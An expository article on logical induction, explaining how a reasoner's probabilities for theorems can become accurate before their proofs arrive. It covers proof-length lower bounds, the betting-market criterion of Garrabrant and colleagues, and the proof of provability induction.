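# Outpacing deduction: how beliefs about theorems can become accurate before the proofs arrive

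## Statements that are quick to write and slow to prove

In logic and computer science, a reasoner *outpaces deduction* when its beliefs about a series of statements become accurate before proofs of those statements arrive. This is part of the study of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that the reasoner has not yet worked out, even though they follow from axioms it accepts or from a program whose text it has. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) made the idea exact by describing a reasoner that receives theorems from a slow, reliable procedure and must assign each statement a probability long before the procedure reaches it.

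Beliefs about theorems can become accurate before the proofs arrive because writing a statement can take far less work than proving it. A statement may take a moment to write down even though its shortest proof has more symbols than anyone could store. If a simple procedure generates a series of similar statements, and the early ones keep turning out true, a reasoner may have grounds for believing the next one without having its proof.

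### Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows

Garrabrant and colleagues begin with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer knows exactly what program it runs but is unsure of the output. If a coin toss that the observer did not see determines the input, thinking will not help, and the observer has to look at the coin. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, and the observer has not done the calculation, thought alone can remove the uncertainty.

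People handle this kind of uncertainty all the time, often sensibly. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that most people, asked for the 10^100th digit of pi, would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth. They do so even though the digit isn't random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run. Mathematicians make finer guesses of the same sort. Before trying any divisors, they can reasonably give a large number N a probability of 1/ln N of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

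Ordinary probability theory has no room for such guesses. One of its basic laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A:

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A ⇒ B.

A law of probability says that if A implies B, then Pr(B) must be at least Pr(A). Let A be the sentence 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1, and let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, then A implies B, because arithmetic rules out any case in which A holds and B fails, so Pr(B) must be 1. If B is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that Pr(B) must be 0. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore assign B a probability of 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't, never 10 per cent. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*.

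The problem extends beyond digits. Yuan lists three conditions that make an assignment of probabilities *coherent*. A trivially true sentence has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and the probability of any sentence A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B", where B is a second sentence. Given the axioms, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so a coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms gives every theorem probability 1 from the start. Such a reasoner can be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

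The usual defence of these laws is the Dutch book argument, which says that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. This test is too strict for logical facts. Suppose a bookmaker has computed the 87,653rd digit and found that it is not a 7. The bookmaker can charge ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7, and anyone who thinks the chance is one in ten will accept that price. The buyer is certain to lose, but only because the bookmaker has done a calculation that the buyer has not, which seems a poor reason to call the buyer irrational.

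The difficulty has been familiar since at least Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), which proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a different one, which holds people to the laws of probability only as far as they know the relevant logical facts. Under a relaxation of this kind, Pr(A) may exceed Pr(B) until somebody proves that A implies B. This removes the demand for omniscience, but as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it leaves open what probability B should have in the meantime. A person may give the digit a 10 per cent chance of being a 7, or a 95 per cent chance, and the relaxed laws provide no standard for judging which is better.

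### Theories, deductive processes and the proof lag

Defining what it would mean for beliefs to run ahead of proofs requires defining when the proofs arrive. A *theory* is a set of axioms, and its theorems are the statements that follow from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for addition and multiplication of whole numbers and for proof by mathematical induction.

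A *deductive process* is a procedure that outputs a growing finite set of proved sentences, day by day. In the notation of Garrabrant and colleagues it is a computable sequence of finite sets

D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …

where Dₙ holds whatever the process has proved by day n. Their standard example takes Dₙ to be all the theorems of PA that have a proof of at most n characters. Each Dₙ is finite because only finitely many strings are that short, and every theorem of PA enters sooner or later because every theorem has a proof of some finite length. The "days" simply count stages. For a more homely picture one may imagine a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

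While the process runs, the reasoner fills in a very large spreadsheet. Each row is for a sentence and each column is for a day, and on day n the reasoner writes probabilities in column n. Requiring written entries separates what a reasoner has concluded from what it could conclude with more work. For example, anyone can tell that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but most people have to stop and count if the sentence has several dozen ones.

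A list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is an *efficiently computable sequence* if some program, given n, writes out φₙ in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The limit applies only to writing the sentences. Take the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of pi is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that Ack(4, 4) is far beyond anything a computer could count to. A program can write this sentence quickly for every n because the sentence needs to contain only the function's definition, not its value, but deciding whether the sentence is true can take far longer.

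Let f(n) be the day on which the deductive process settles φₙ. The *proof lag* is the wait from day n, when the reasoner has to judge φₙ, to day f(n). In the PA example, f(n) is the length of the shortest proof of φₙ (or of its negation, if φₙ is false). So how large the lag can be depends on how much longer proofs can be than the sentences they prove.

### How much longer a proof can be than its theorem

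The first proof of a theorem is often needlessly long. Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, recall that Ruffini's argument that equations of the fifth degree have no general solution in radicals ran to 500 pages, and that Abel later needed nine. The question is therefore whether some formula, however generous, limits the length of the shortest proof in terms of the length of the theorem.

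No computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof in PA. Calude and Staiger give a short argument for this, which also works for any other consistent theory with enough arithmetic and a mechanical test for proofs. Suppose there were a computable function g such that every theorem S of length |S| had a proof shorter than g(|S|). Then a routine could tell theorems from non-theorems. Given a sentence S, it would compute g(|S|) and check the finitely many proofs shorter than that, answering yes if one of them proves S and no otherwise. The routine would always stop, and by the supposition its answer would always be right. But it follows from the work of Gödel and Turing that no routine can do this for PA, so g cannot exist. In particular, for any number N, PA has a theorem whose shortest proof is more than N times as long as the theorem. The result fails for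 weaker theories in which a routine can tell theorems from non-theorems, such as the arithmetic of addition alone.

This establishes that theorems with enormous proofs exist, but not that they come in efficiently computable sequences, which the proof lag requires. Calude and Staiger mention a self-referential sentence that can be used to build such a sequence: "This statement has no proof in PA that contains fewer than N symbols." If PA is consistent, the sentence is true, because if it had a proof that short, PA could verify the proof and so also prove the sentence false. The sentence is also a theorem, because PA can prove it by checking every string of fewer than N symbols and finding that none is a proof of it. Its shortest proof therefore has at least N symbols. Let N be 2ⁿ. In binary, 2ⁿ takes n + 1 digits, so a program can write the nth sentence almost at once, while the shortest proof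 of that sentence has at least 2ⁿ symbols.

Sentences with less contrived meanings behave similarly. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) reviews results on the statement that a theory has no proof of a contradiction with N symbols or fewer. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof of this statement in the theory itself has at least N^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. Pudlák later raised the lower limit, for a suitable formalisation, to roughly N/(log N)² and reduced the upper limit to a constant multiple of N. When N = 2ⁿ, the proof length is therefore close to 2ⁿ. An exponentially growing lag is realistic, and replacing 2ⁿ with a faster-growing function that has a short definition makes the lag worse.

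For any one sequence, however, the lag can only grow so fast. If every sentence on an efficiently computable list is a theorem, then f is computable, since we can find f(n) by searching through proofs until one for φₙ appears. But no single computable function bounds f for all such lists.

Proof length also depends on the theory in which one works. First-order arithmetic deals with numbers, second-order arithmetic also with sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic also with sets of those sets, and so on. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that, for theorems provable at one order, no computable function bounds the length of their shortest proofs at that order in terms of the length of their proofs at the next order up. A hundred-step proof in second-order arithmetic therefore gives no usable estimate of the length of the shortest first-order proof, even when one exists. Gödel never published a proof.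 As Buss recounts, others proved the claim for length counted in symbols, in 1952 and again in 1971. Gödel himself had counted steps. Partial results for that version came in 1973 and 1989, and Buss's own proof for the standard language of arithmetic dates from 1994.

George Boolos gave the speed-up a vivid concrete case in "A Curious Inference" (1987), which Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, sets out premise by premise. Three premises describe a function f of two positive whole numbers (no relation to the proof lag):

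f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The other two are that the number 1 has a property D and that whenever x has D, so does x + 1. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

The premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x and f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ, while f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3, 4) is 65,536, which is also f(4, 3), and f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos. f(5, 5) is far larger. Anybody who understands the premises sees that the conclusion follows, because D holds of 1 and passes from each number to the next, and f(5, 5) is a number. But first-order logic can't express "and so on for all the numbers one can reach from 1", so a derivation has to work its way up step by step. Boolos estimated that any first-order derivation contains at least as many symbols as f(4, 4). Ketland (2025), who formalized the inference in a proof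 assistant in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, calls the shortest first-order derivation "astronomically huge". In second-order logic, one can define the set of numbers reachable from 1, show that applying f to members of the set always gives another member, and finish the proof in under a page.

The effect also occurs with small numbers. If each of 100 people lives in exactly one of 99 houses, then two of the people share a house. Ketland guesses that a first-order derivation of this that doesn't use numbers or sets would probably need more than 10⁸ symbols. His desktop theorem prover took about 21 minutes on a version of the same principle for the number seven.

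Someone who accepts Boolos's conclusion after a page of second-order reasoning avoids a long proof by using a shorter one in a stronger theory. A reasoner who outpaces deduction keeps the original theory and comes to believe the sentence without a proof in any theory, based on how similar sentences have turned out.

### A program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2

The main example Garrabrant and colleagues give is a program, prg, that accepts any positive whole number and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Its running time grows very quickly with the input, and the theory cannot prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2 for every input. One such program, given n, checks whether any string of up to 2ⁿ symbols is a PA proof of 0 = 1, and outputs 3 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. If PA is consistent, the program never outputs 3, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove that.

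Now consider the individual cases. Sentence n on the list is

prg(n) = 0 or prg(n) = 1 or prg(n) = 2.

Each of these is a theorem, because one can run prg on n until it finishes and turn the record of the computation into a proof. The list is also efficiently computable, since writing sentence n requires only the text of the program and the numeral for n. So one can quickly write out thousands of these theorems, while the deductive process will confirm them one at a time, at ever longer intervals.

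Suppose the process settles sentence n on day f(n) = 2ⁿ.

| Sentence | Day on which the reasoner judges it | Day on which the process settles it | Wait in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| prg(10) is 0, 1 or 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 |
| prg(20) is 0, 1 or 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,556 |
| prg(30) is 0, 1 or 2 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,794 |

In calendar days, the first wait would last a little under three years, the second about 2,900 years and the third some 2.9 million years. When the reasoner has to judge the thirtieth sentence, on day 30, the process has settled only the first four, on days 2, 4, 8 and 16. When it has to judge the millionth, on day 1,000,000, the process has settled nineteen. The number of settled sentences keeps growing, but it falls further and further behind the position of the sentence being judged.

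Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any f, a certain class of reasoners will from some point on give sentence n a probability close to 1 by day n. If these reasoners had to wait for the proofs, they could not form a sound opinion about sentence 30 until around day 1,073,741,824.

### Accuracy on the diagonal

The phrase "by day n" needs a definition. Write ℙₙ(φ) for the probability that the reasoner gives sentence φ on day n, let φ₁, φ₂, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and let p₁, p₂, … be an efficiently computable sequence of rational numbers, the target probabilities. The reasoner assigns the targets to the sentences *in a timely manner* if for every ε > 0 there is a number N such that for all n > N

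|ℙₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε.

The target is 1 for a theorem and 0 for a sentence that the theory refutes. If φₙ is the statement that a sum of n ones is even, the targets therefore alternate between 0 and 1 as n increases. Targets can also lie between 0 and 1, and 0.1 is the natural choice for "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7" while nobody can work out the digit.

In the spreadsheet, where the rows are the sentences of the list and the columns are the days, the definition concerns only the main diagonal (sentence 1 on day 1, sentence 2 on day 2, and so on). For the prg list with ε = 0.01, every diagonal entry beyond some row N must be above 0.99. N can be arbitrarily large, so a reasoner that judges the first trillion sentences absurdly and all the later ones well still meets the definition.

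Choosing sentence n on day n looks arbitrary, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, but the choice matters little if the reasoner is timely on *every* efficiently computable sequence of theorems. If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is such a sequence, then its even-numbered and odd-numbered members each form another one. The reasoner is therefore eventually right about both φ₂ₙ and φ₂ₙ₊₁ on day n, which means it keeps up with two sentences a day. The sequence whose nth member is φ with index n² is also efficiently computable, because a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial, so the reasoner is eventually right about that member on day n too. The same holds for an index such as 10n³ + 3.

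The argument does not extend beyond polynomials. Writing out member number 2ⁿ of an efficiently computable list may take time polynomial in 2ⁿ, which is exponential in n, so the list made up of these members may not be efficiently computable.

Garrabrant and colleagues study reasoners called logical inductors, whose probabilities no efficient betting strategy can exploit. A further theorem shows that if a logical inductor's probabilities for the sentences approach the targets in the limit, then for large n its probability for φₙ is close to pₙ on day n and stays close every day after, even during a long wait for the proof. Checking the probability of each φₙ on day n is therefore a fair test of whether such a reasoner has learned a pattern.

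### What does not count as outpacing

A simple reasoner can eventually be right about every theorem. It starts by assigning probability 0 to every sentence, then searches through all possible proofs and changes a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. Every theorem eventually gets probability 1, and no other sentence does. But this reasoner fails on the diagonal, which consists of its probabilities for sentence n on day n. In the prg example, its probability for sentence 10 is 0 on day 10 and stays there until day 1,024. For sentence 30, it is 0 for over a billion days. Whenever the reasoner has not found the proof of sentence n by day n, the diagonal entry is wrong by the largest possible amount. Garrabrant and colleagues call being right in time, rather than only in the limit, "the real trick".

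A credulous reasoner that gives probability 1 to every sentence passes the test that a cautious one fails, because it is right about sentence n on day n for each list of theorems, with no delay and with N equal to zero. But it also gives probability 1 to false sentences such as "prg(10) = 3". Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) make this point about programs that eventually halt in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the same work: expecting them all to halt is no achievement if one expects the same of programs that run forever. Any claim to outpace deduction therefore has to cover falsehoods as well. The reasoner that gives the prg sentences probabilities tending to 1 must also give probabilities tending to 0 to the members of any efficiently computable list of refutable sentences, such as "prg(n) = 3". Doing this for prg alone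 is not enough, since a programmer could build in the right answers for one program. The requirement has to cover all efficiently computable lists, including those that nobody had in mind when designing the reasoner.

Some lists of sentences give a reasoner no opportunity to outpace deduction. Suppose a program checks candidate proofs in PA and, on day n, writes down the theorem it has most recently confirmed. Everything on its list is a theorem, and the program can easily keep within a polynomial time limit. A reasoner that gives the nth entry probability 1 on day n is right every time, but it has anticipated nothing, because the program found the proof before writing the sentence. Since the number of strings grows exponentially with their length, a polynomial-time search can by day n have exhausted only proofs of length on the order of log n. The deductive process in the PA example included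 theorems with proofs that short long before day n, so the list has no proof lag to overcome. The prg list is different because its recipe writes out sentence 30 without running prg on 30.

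## Why a reasoner that cannot be exploited must learn the pattern

Garrabrant and colleagues use a single condition on the reasoner's probabilities to cover every efficiently computable list, because there are infinitely many lists and nobody could design a reasoner to handle them one at a time. They treat the probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet, and require that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited gains at those prices while risking only a limited sum. A reasoner that kept giving low probabilities to the theorems on such a list would break the condition, because a simple strategy could keep buying those theorems cheaply forever.

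### Probabilities as prices

A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Its *price* is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence. If ℙₙ(φ) = 0.5, then on day n anyone may buy a share in φ from the reasoner, or sell one to the reasoner, for 50 cents. A buyer gains 50 cents if φ is true and loses 50 cents if it is false, and the reverse holds for a seller. Garrabrant and colleagues call the sequence of daily price lists a *market*, although a single reasoner sets all the prices.

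A *trader* is a betting strategy that supplies an order for each day, listing the sentences to trade in and how many shares of each to buy or sell. The number of shares may depend on the prices up to and including that day, so the order is a formula with prices as variables, such as "buy 0.9 − p shares in φ, where p is today's price of φ". A trader is efficiently computable if some program can write out the formula for day n in time polynomial in n. The program doesn't have to compute the prices, which may take the reasoner far longer.

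Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share in Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares in the equation for $3.60, sells three shares in its denial for 15 cents, and sells one share in Goldbach's conjecture for 98 cents, paying $2.47 overall. Its four shares in the equation are worth $4.00, and it owes nothing on the denial. The trader gains $1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false and 53 cents if it is true, because it then owes a dollar on the share it sold.

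### Unlimited gains from a limited stake

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. Let t be the day on which the deductive process proves the sentence. Before then, as far as the process has shown, the shares might be worthless, so the trader has up to t/2 dollars at risk. From day t onwards, every share is worth $1, a profit of 50 cents. If t is 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk, but it is $500 ahead by day 1,000 and its gains keep growing without limit.

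Applying this idea to sentences that the process has not settled requires a way to value shares in them. Garrabrant and colleagues use *worlds*, which assign "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It may still be impossible for a reason that the process has not yet reached. In each plausible world, the trader's cash and shares have a definite total value. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over every day n and every world plausible on day n, are bounded below but not above.

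Under this valuation, a trader can profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once the process has proved "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

The lower limit rules out strategies that would otherwise look profitable. Suppose the process settles prg sentence n on day 2ⁿ, and a share in each sentence costs 80 cents on the day the reasoner has to judge it. A trader that buys one share in the new sentence every day has spent $800 by day 1,000, when the process has settled only nine of its purchases. In a world where the other 991 sentences are false, it has lost $791. By day 1,000,000, the worst case is a loss of $799,981. Every share will eventually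 be worth a dollar, but the trader's possible losses grow without limit in the meantime, so it does not exploit the market.

A market meets the *logical induction criterion* relative to a given deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A market that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

### Provability induction and its proof

*Provability induction* is the theorem that a logical inductor outpaces deduction. It has one part for theorems and one for refutable sentences:

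If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, then ℙₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 as n grows.

If ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, … is an efficiently computable sequence of refutable sentences, then ℙₙ(ψₙ) tends to 0.

The proof assumes that the part about theorems fails and finds a trader that exploits the market. It uses three premises:

1. A program can write out φₙ in time polynomial in n.
2. The deductive process proves every φₙ sooner or later, on some day f(n).
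3. For some ε > 0, the price ℙₙ(φₙ) is below 1 − ε for infinitely many n.

The third premise is equivalent to saying that the prices don't tend to 1, since a price can't exceed 1. In Garrabrant and colleagues' proof sketch, the trader waits for a day n on which φₙ costs less than 1 − ε and buys one share. It then buys nothing more until the process has proved φₙ. At that point the share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained more than ε. The trader then waits for the next day on which that day's sentence costs less than 1 − ε, and repeats the process.

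With ε = 0.20, the trader buys at any price below 80 cents. The table shows five purchases at made-up prices, under two assumptions that keep the numbers readable: the process settles sentence n on day n², and each new sentence is priced below 80 cents on the day the previous share pays off.

| Day of purchase | Price | Day of settlement | Worst possible balance while waiting | Balance after settlement |
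|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.75 | 100 | −$0.75 | $0.25 |
| 100 | $0.60 | 10,000 | −$0.35 | $0.65 |
| 10,000 | $0.79 | 10⁸ | −$0.14 | $0.86 |
| 10⁸ | $0.78 | 10¹⁶ | $0.08 | $1.08 |
| 10¹⁶ | $0.70 | 10³² | $0.38 | $1.38 |

Each settled purchase brings in more than 20 cents, so five bring in more than $1 and five hundred bring in more than $100. The trader never has more than one unsettled share, so its balance never falls below −$0.80. By the third premise there is always another cheap sentence to come, so its gains grow without limit and it exploits the market. But a logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits, so the third premise must be false. The same argument works for every positive ε, so the prices tend to 1.

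If the sentences are refutable, the trader sells one share of ψₙ whenever its price on day n is above ε. The trader collects the price and would owe a dollar if ψₙ were true, so it risks at most 1 − ε. Once the process has refuted ψₙ, the trader keeps what it collected. If it could do this infinitely often, it would again make unlimited gains, so the prices must tend to 0. Together, the two parts rule out both a credulous reasoner that believes everything and a cautious one that waits for proofs.

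The argument holds however fast f grows. If the process settles sentence n on day 2ⁿ, a share bought on day 1,024 pays off on day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. The criterion sets no deadline for the gains, so provability induction holds for any proof lag but gives no date by which the prices must be accurate.

### What happens without the premises

The trader has to name φₙ in its order for day n, and it has only polynomial time to write the order. If writing φₙ took 2ⁿ steps, the trader could not place the order until much later, when the price on day n would no longer be available. Polynomial time was chosen partly for convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could define the criterion with a narrower class of traders, such as those that need no more than n² steps. A reasoner that met the narrower criterion could be faster to run, but the criterion would require it to learn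 fewer patterns.

If the process never settles some members of the list, the trader may buy a share in one of them and never buy another, because its money stays tied up. The theorem can fail in such cases. Take a sentence φ that the theory neither proves nor refutes, and the list that repeats φ every day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for φ tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the price tended to 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, yet the number of its shares would grow without limit. Because the process never refutes φ, on every day there is a plausible world in which each share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the price from tending to 1.

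The argument still works if finitely many sentences on the list are false. Suppose three are false and the trader buys all of them at just under 80 cents. It loses almost $2.40, which it recovers with twelve successful purchases that gain at least 20 cents each. Any finite number of false sentences costs the trader a finite sum, while its later gains are unlimited. The same result can be shown without betting by replacing each false sentence with "1 = 1". The new list consists entirely of theorems, and a program can still write it out efficiently because it needs only a finite table of exceptions. Provability induction then implies that the prices on the new list tend to 1. The old list differs in only finitely many places, so its prices also tend to 1. If infinitely many sentences are false, the trader's losses may keep pace with its gains, and the argument is inconclusive.

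A market meets the criterion only if no efficient trader can exploit it, so nobody has to know in advance which trader is right. The trader for the prg list is a program that writes "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", compares the price with a fixed threshold and places an order. It contains no proof that the sentences are theorems. Another program, just as short, buys shares in "prg(n) = 3" and loses its money. The criterion covers both programs. Even if no mathematician has noticed a pattern, then, some trader would profit if the reasoner failed to learn it.

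### Traders that respond gradually to prices

The trader in the sketch buys a whole share at 79.99 cents and nothing at 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues do not allow such jumps. The number of shares a trader orders must be a continuous function of the prices, so that a small enough change in price makes only a small change in the order.

A trader's purchases and sales must vary continuously with prices because some sentences refer to the market's own prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is less than 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a share is worth $1. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise therefore profits at any price the reasoner chooses. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner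 can choose that price.

To repair the proof, Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp threshold with a ramp. For ε = 0.20, the new trader orders a full share when φₙ costs 80 cents or less on day n, nothing when it costs 90 cents or more, and a proportionate fraction in between. At 85 cents it orders half a share. It also scales each order by the fraction of a share it can still buy, so its unsettled purchases never total more than one share. If it buys half a share today at 85 cents and tomorrow's sentence costs 75 cents, it buys another half share, then waits for a purchase to settle before buying more.

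The trader also needs to find out in polynomial time whether a sentence has been settled. Working out everything the process has proved by day n may take much longer than that. So on day n the trader goes through each stage of the process up to the nth, spends at most n steps on each, and checks whether the sentence has been settled, which takes on the order of n² steps in total. The trader may learn that a sentence was settled long after it happened, but it never treats an open sentence as settled.

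Let S be the total number of shares that the trader has bought so far, counting fractions. It paid at most 1 − ε/2 per share, and all but at most one of the S shares are known to be worth a dollar each. In every plausible world its balance is therefore at least

(S − 1) − (1 − ε/2)S = (ε/2)S − 1.

For ε = 0.20 this is 0.10 × S − 1. The balance can't fall below −$1, and it grows without limit if S does. To show that S grows without limit, suppose it didn't. Then from some day on, the trader's remaining purchases would add up to less than half a share. The process would eventually settle everything the trader had bought before that day, leaving the trader room to buy more than half a share. The next time φₙ cost less than 80 cents on day n, the trader would do so, contradicting the supposition. The ramp halves the guaranteed gain per share, from 20 cents to 10, but the conclusion is the same.

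### Computing prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Provability induction would be vacuous if no reasoner could meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process some computable market meets it, and they give an algorithm that produces one.

The algorithm starts by listing all the efficient traders. It goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial, and each pair defines a trader. On day n, the algorithm runs the program for the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid order by then, the algorithm uses that order. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. The list also includes many useless traders.

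A routine called Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number, and scales down each day's order so that the trader cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. If the trader's original orders would already have cost it b dollars in some plausible world on an earlier day, Budgeter cancels all its further orders. A trader that never comes close to losing b dollars trades exactly as before.

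TradingFirm combines all these traders into one. It brings in the kth trader on day k, with every possible budget b = 1, 2, 3, …, and multiplies the orders of each version by 2^(−k−b). The version with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so the firm can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. If one version of some trader makes unlimited gains, the firm does too, because its losses on the other traders never exceed $2. For example, trader 10 with a budget of $1 has a weight of 1/2,048, so the firm receives a dollar for every $2,048 that this version gains. The firm therefore exploits the market whenever any efficient trader does.

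MarketMaker then takes the firm's order for day n, with the prices still blank, and sets prices at which the order cannot gain more than 2^(−n) dollars in any world. To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting them. The rule raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the orders are, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, any sentence the firm still buys must already be at $1, since otherwise the rule would raise its price, and any sentence it still sells must already be at $0. Nobody can profit by buying at $1 or selling at $0. The exact prices may not be rational numbers, so MarketMaker tries lists of rational prices until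 it finds one close enough to keep the order's gain within the 2^(−n) limit.

Each day TradingFirm writes its order using the prices of earlier days, and MarketMaker then sets the new prices. The firm can gain at most $1/2 on day 1, $1/4 on day 2, $1/8 on day 3 and so on, so its total gain never reaches $1. The firm therefore does not exploit the market, and it follows that no efficient trader does.

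A simplified case with two traders shows how the prices come to reflect a pattern. Trader 2 has a total weight of 1/4 and buys the new sentence on the ramp described above, while trader 3 has a total weight of 1/8 and sells a share whenever the price is above 60 cents. If both are free to trade, their orders cancel at 85 cents, where the buyer orders half a share with weight 1/4 and the seller offers a whole share with weight 1/8. If the sentences keep turning out to be theorems, the seller keeps losing. Once the seller has lost a dollar, Budgeter stops the version of it with a $1 budget, which leaves the seller with a weight of about 1/16. The orders now cancel at 87.5 cents. After the seller loses another dollar, the price is 88.75 cents, and it keeps rising towards 90. Traders with a smaller ε, which keep buying above 90 cents, can push it closer to $1.

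The algorithm needs no information about what the sentences mean. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the deductive process may supply only messages such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". The prices come to reflect whichever theory the process proves theorems in, such as arithmetic or set theory. The algorithm takes an enormous amount of time to run because it searches blindly through the traders and the possible prices.

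*Defensive forecasting*, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer described in 2005, also chooses probabilities in response to a continuous betting strategy. The forecaster sees how an opponent would bet at each possible probability and picks one at which the opponent cannot gain, whatever the outcome. In the basic version, the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. But a logical inductor must assign a probability to every sentence of a language at once, and there is no limit on how long it may wait for an answer.

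### Patterns that stay learned

Provability induction concerns the price of φₙ on day n. By itself it does not prevent the price from falling on day n + 1 and staying low until the proof arrives. The theorem that excludes this, and that makes the diagonal a fair test, is called *persistence of knowledge*. Write ℙ∞(φ) for the limit of φ's price as the days go on, and let p₁, p₂, … be an efficiently computable sequence of rational probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the difference between ℙ∞(φₙ) and pₙ tends to 0, then so does

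the largest value of |ℙₘ(φₙ) − pₙ| over all days m ≥ n.

For a list of theorems, every limiting price ℙ∞(φₙ) is 1. This follows from applying provability induction to the list that repeats a single theorem every day. Persistence of knowledge, with pₙ = 1, then implies that for every ε > 0, each sentence φₙ far enough down the list has a price within ε of $1 on day n and every day after.

A small change to the trader in the proof sketch shows why this holds for theorems. On day m, the trader checks the prices of φ₁ through φₘ, which it can write out in polynomial time, and buys a share in one that costs less than 1 − ε. If infinitely many sentences φₙ fell below that price at some point after day n, the trader could always find another share to buy once its last one had paid off. It would gain at least ε each time and never risk more than a dollar.

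The limit ℙ∞(φ) exists for every sentence φ, including those that the theory neither proves nor disproves. If the price of φ kept moving back and forth between below 60 cents and above 80 cents, a trader could buy a share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, making at least 20 cents per swing without proving anything. A logical inductor's price for a sentence therefore can't swing by that much infinitely often.

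### Why a thinker who never bets might care

We have seen what follows if nobody can exploit a reasoner's probabilities, but not yet why a good reasoner's probabilities should be unexploitable. A mathematician who thinks about prg all day but never bets will lose no money, however bad her probabilities are.

People have raised the same objection to the Dutch book arguments for ordinary probability theory, which go back to Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937). Ramsey replied that, in a sense, we are betting all the time. Someone who goes to the station is betting that the train will run, and would stay at home if she thought it unlikely enough. We bet on our beliefs about programs in the same way. A programmer who gives every sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" a probability of one half will keep paying for precautions against an output of 3 that never occurs.

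This reply does not apply to a reasoner who never acts on her beliefs about theorems. But she presumably cares whether they are accurate, and the traders' gains also measure accuracy. A trader that buys a theorem at price p gains 1 − p, which is the difference between the reasoner's probability and the theorem's truth value of 1. If a trader can make unlimited gains on a list of theorems, the reasoner's errors on that list add up to an unlimited total, and a simple program could have identified them. That seems a good reason to want different probabilities, even if she never bets.

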